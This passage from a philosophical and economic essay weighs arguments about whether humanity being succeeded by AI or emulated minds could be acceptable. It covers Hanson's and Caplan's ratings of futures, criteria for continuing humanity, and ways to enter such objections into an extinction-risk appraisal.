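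Hanson's argument from fear can't decide the matter, because supporters of replacement may have motives of their own. Kulveit suggests in *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that AI progress and its risks are painful to think about, and that ideas presenting replacement as good spread partly because they relieve that pain. Both diagnoses may be true of some people, but neither fear nor a wish for comfort shows whether a person is right about the danger.

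Caplan also got Hanson to rate possible futures from 0 for the worst to 10 for the best (Econlib, 2016). Hanson gave a 2 to humans continuing without any AI until they die out naturally, and a 5 to reaching the age of ems. If biological humans died out a year later, he lowered the score only to 4.9.

Caplan wrote that robots wiping out humanity would be the worst thing that ever happened, and that an infinite population of ems (emulated human brains) would not make up for it. Hanson replied that a drop from 5.0 to 4.9 would be a huge harm if the total value of the future was huge. He also called it "numerological" to care only about creatures made of particular atoms.

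The drop may be huge in absolute terms, but it hardly affects any decision. On Hanson's scale, ems add 3 points and the loss of every biological human subtracts 0.1, so he would prefer the age of ems to a world without AI even if human extinction were certain to follow. Caplan's position has the opposite problem, because if no number of happy ems could offset any chance of extinction, he would have to refuse even a one-in-a-trillion risk. Yet he wrote that he hoped the age of ems would come, because he expected ems to be docile.

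### What would have to continue

Finneron-Burns notes in *‘Humanity’* that Frick leaves open what it means for humanity to survive. She doubts that most people think humanity is just all living humans, since they talk about it almost as if it were a corporate body with changing members. If humanity is like that, some successors might count as a continuation of it. The most obvious things they might need to have in common with us are bodies, memories, culture and values.

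Morton (2018), in *Species Identity*, argues that values matter more than human DNA. He imagines a future race with plenty of human DNA that is aggressive, selfish and destructive. He says we should hesitate to leave such creatures a planet, and might even help a non-human species that would thwart them. He also imagines beings who care for one another and the Earth much better than we do. They might not share all our values, because they have thought more deeply than we can. If their values are developments of ours, he thinks we should make way for them, at some sacrifice if necessary.

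| Possible successors | Human bodies | Human memories | Human culture | Values like ours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruel biological descendants | yes | no | some | no |
| Uploaded people | no | yes | yes | yes, at first |
| Machines trained on human writing | no | no | much of it | unknown |
| Kind aliens | no | no | no | yes |

Morton is persuasive about the cruel descendants. But if only values matter, kind aliens who have never heard of us would continue humanity as well as our grandchildren could. Few people would accept that. Cohen can explain why. Someone who values a particular thing values the thing itself as well as its good qualities, and so won't accept a substitute with the same qualities.

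Panickssery judges a succession by how it happens rather than by its outcome. She accepts the evolution of chimpanzees into humans, because each generation came from the last and none was replaced. She would not have accepted, on the chimpanzees' behalf, a takeover by llamas they had raised for meat, even if the llamas had become clever and good and had sterilized the chimpanzees peacefully. She might even accept uploading her family and letting their descendants evolve at enormous speed, provided that every life along the way was real. She values her children for themselves, not for the grandchildren they could produce.

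Her test excludes today's AI projects but allows some very strange descendants. A long enough chain of small changes could produce beings indistinguishable from the machines she refuses. She would have to say that the two groups differ only in their history, as an original painting differs from a perfect copy. That isn't absurd, but somebody who cares about where the future ends up will find her test too permissive. One reader suggested instead that he would want to meet a successor first and see whether it gave him the joy he feels watching a child play and learn.

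### Entering the objections in the appraisal

An appraiser can treat these objections as preferences with a price, as an extra value in the total, or as a limit that no gain can override. The figures below come from applying each method to the sample proposal, using Jones's formulas with γ = 2. Without the objections, the extinction-risk cutoff is 4.9% if mortality doesn't change and 29% if it halves.

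Pride and loyalty are best measured by how much consumption people would give up to keep humans pre-eminent. Suppose they would give up a fifth of their present consumption every year, which would lower yearly utility from 6 to 5.75. If they lose the same 0.25 in every year after machines take over, the cutoffs fall to 1.3% and 26%. The version with halved mortality still passes at a 10% risk, and would fail only if people were willing to give up about 59% of their present consumption.

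The result depends on when people would pay. They would be much richer in the machine economy, so they could spare a fifth of their consumption more easily then than a fifth of their income today. If the appraiser deducts the payment from consumption in the machine economy, the cutoffs hardly move, to 4.3% and 28.7%. Two surveys could therefore both get the answer "a fifth" but support very different conclusions, if one asked about paying now and the other about paying later.

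The price people would pay to prevent replacement can also rest on a mistaken belief. If they would pay half of it only because they believe that machines will be cruel, and the machines turn out to be gentle, the appraiser should subtract that half. If they would pay because they fear extinction, the appraiser would count that fear twice, since the 10% risk already covers it. And some preferences arguably shouldn't count at all. White homeowners might pay a lot to keep black families off their street, but a decent planner would ignore the offer. Anyone persuaded by Singer would treat species loyalty the same way.

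**An added value** fits continuity, because Frick's argument doesn't depend on what anyone would pay. Let the survival of humanity be worth $H$, on top of the welfare of its members. If mortality halves, the proposal passes when

$$0.9\,(458+H) > 325+H$$

which is true as long as $H$ is below about 872, or 2.7 times all the welfare in the baseline. The extra loss considered in the fifth section, equal to the baseline welfare, was therefore too small to stop the proposal.

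This calculation changes if machines would carry on part of what matters about humanity. If they would carry on half of it, extinction loses only half of $H$, and $H$ would have to be twice as large to stop the proposal. The dispute about bodies, memories, culture and values is therefore about what fraction of $H$ would survive.

The method breaks down when $H$ is very large. A thousand survivors would preserve humanity as well as eight billion would, so they would keep all of $H$. If $H$ is 872, the certain death of 99% of people scores about 875, while a 30% risk of extinction with no other harm to the population scores about 838. An appraiser who set $H$ high enough to reject the proposal would therefore have to prefer killing 99% of humanity to taking that risk.

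Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, looks for a way to protect humanity within a theory that adds up welfare. He finds that every existing theory that ranks outcomes by welfare alone implies that AIs should get all resources if they turn them into welfare far more efficiently than humans do. Giving priority to worse-off groups could avoid this. Suppose, for illustration, that the appraiser takes the square root of each group's welfare before adding, and that AIs get a thousand times more welfare from each unit of resources. The best division then gives humans about a thousandth of the resources. Humanity always gets something, because a group's first units of welfare add so much to the sum. But the answer depends on how the appraiser draws the groups. If every new type of machine counted as its own group, designers could shrink the human share by inventing more types.

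**A limit** on extinction risk is the natural choice for people who agree with Caplan that nothing could make up for extinction. If nobody may add more than 0.1% to that risk, the sample proposal fails however much it improves medicine. AI under human direction also fails, because it carried a risk of 1%.

| How the objection enters | Mortality unchanged | Mortality halved |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | fails (cutoff 4.9%) | passes (29%) |
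| Pride, priced at a fifth of present consumption | fails (1.3%) | passes (26%) |
| Continuity, worth as much as baseline welfare | fails (2.5%) | passes (17%) |
| Limit of 0.1% on added risk | fails | fails |

A limit of zero would be unworkable, since almost any powerful new technology adds some risk. A limit of 0.1% per project would still let a hundred projects together create a 9.5% risk, almost as much as the sample proposal. It could also forbid a project that made humanity safer. If other dangers carry a 2% risk of extinction, a machine that added 0.5% at the start and then halved those dangers would lower the total to about 1.5%, but it would exceed the limit. A ceiling on total risk over a century would fix both problems, but someone would have to divide the allowed risk among countries and companies.

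People who want a limit may care more about who imposes the risk than about how large it is. They could forbid anyone to end humanity, or risk ending it, on behalf of people who haven't agreed. That rule would stop the sample proposal without requiring anybody to have children. A strict duty to keep the species going might require that if birth rates fell far enough. But the rule would also leave people free to choose Shiller's slow extinction one family at a time, and someone who values humanity as Frick does could only try to persuade them not to.
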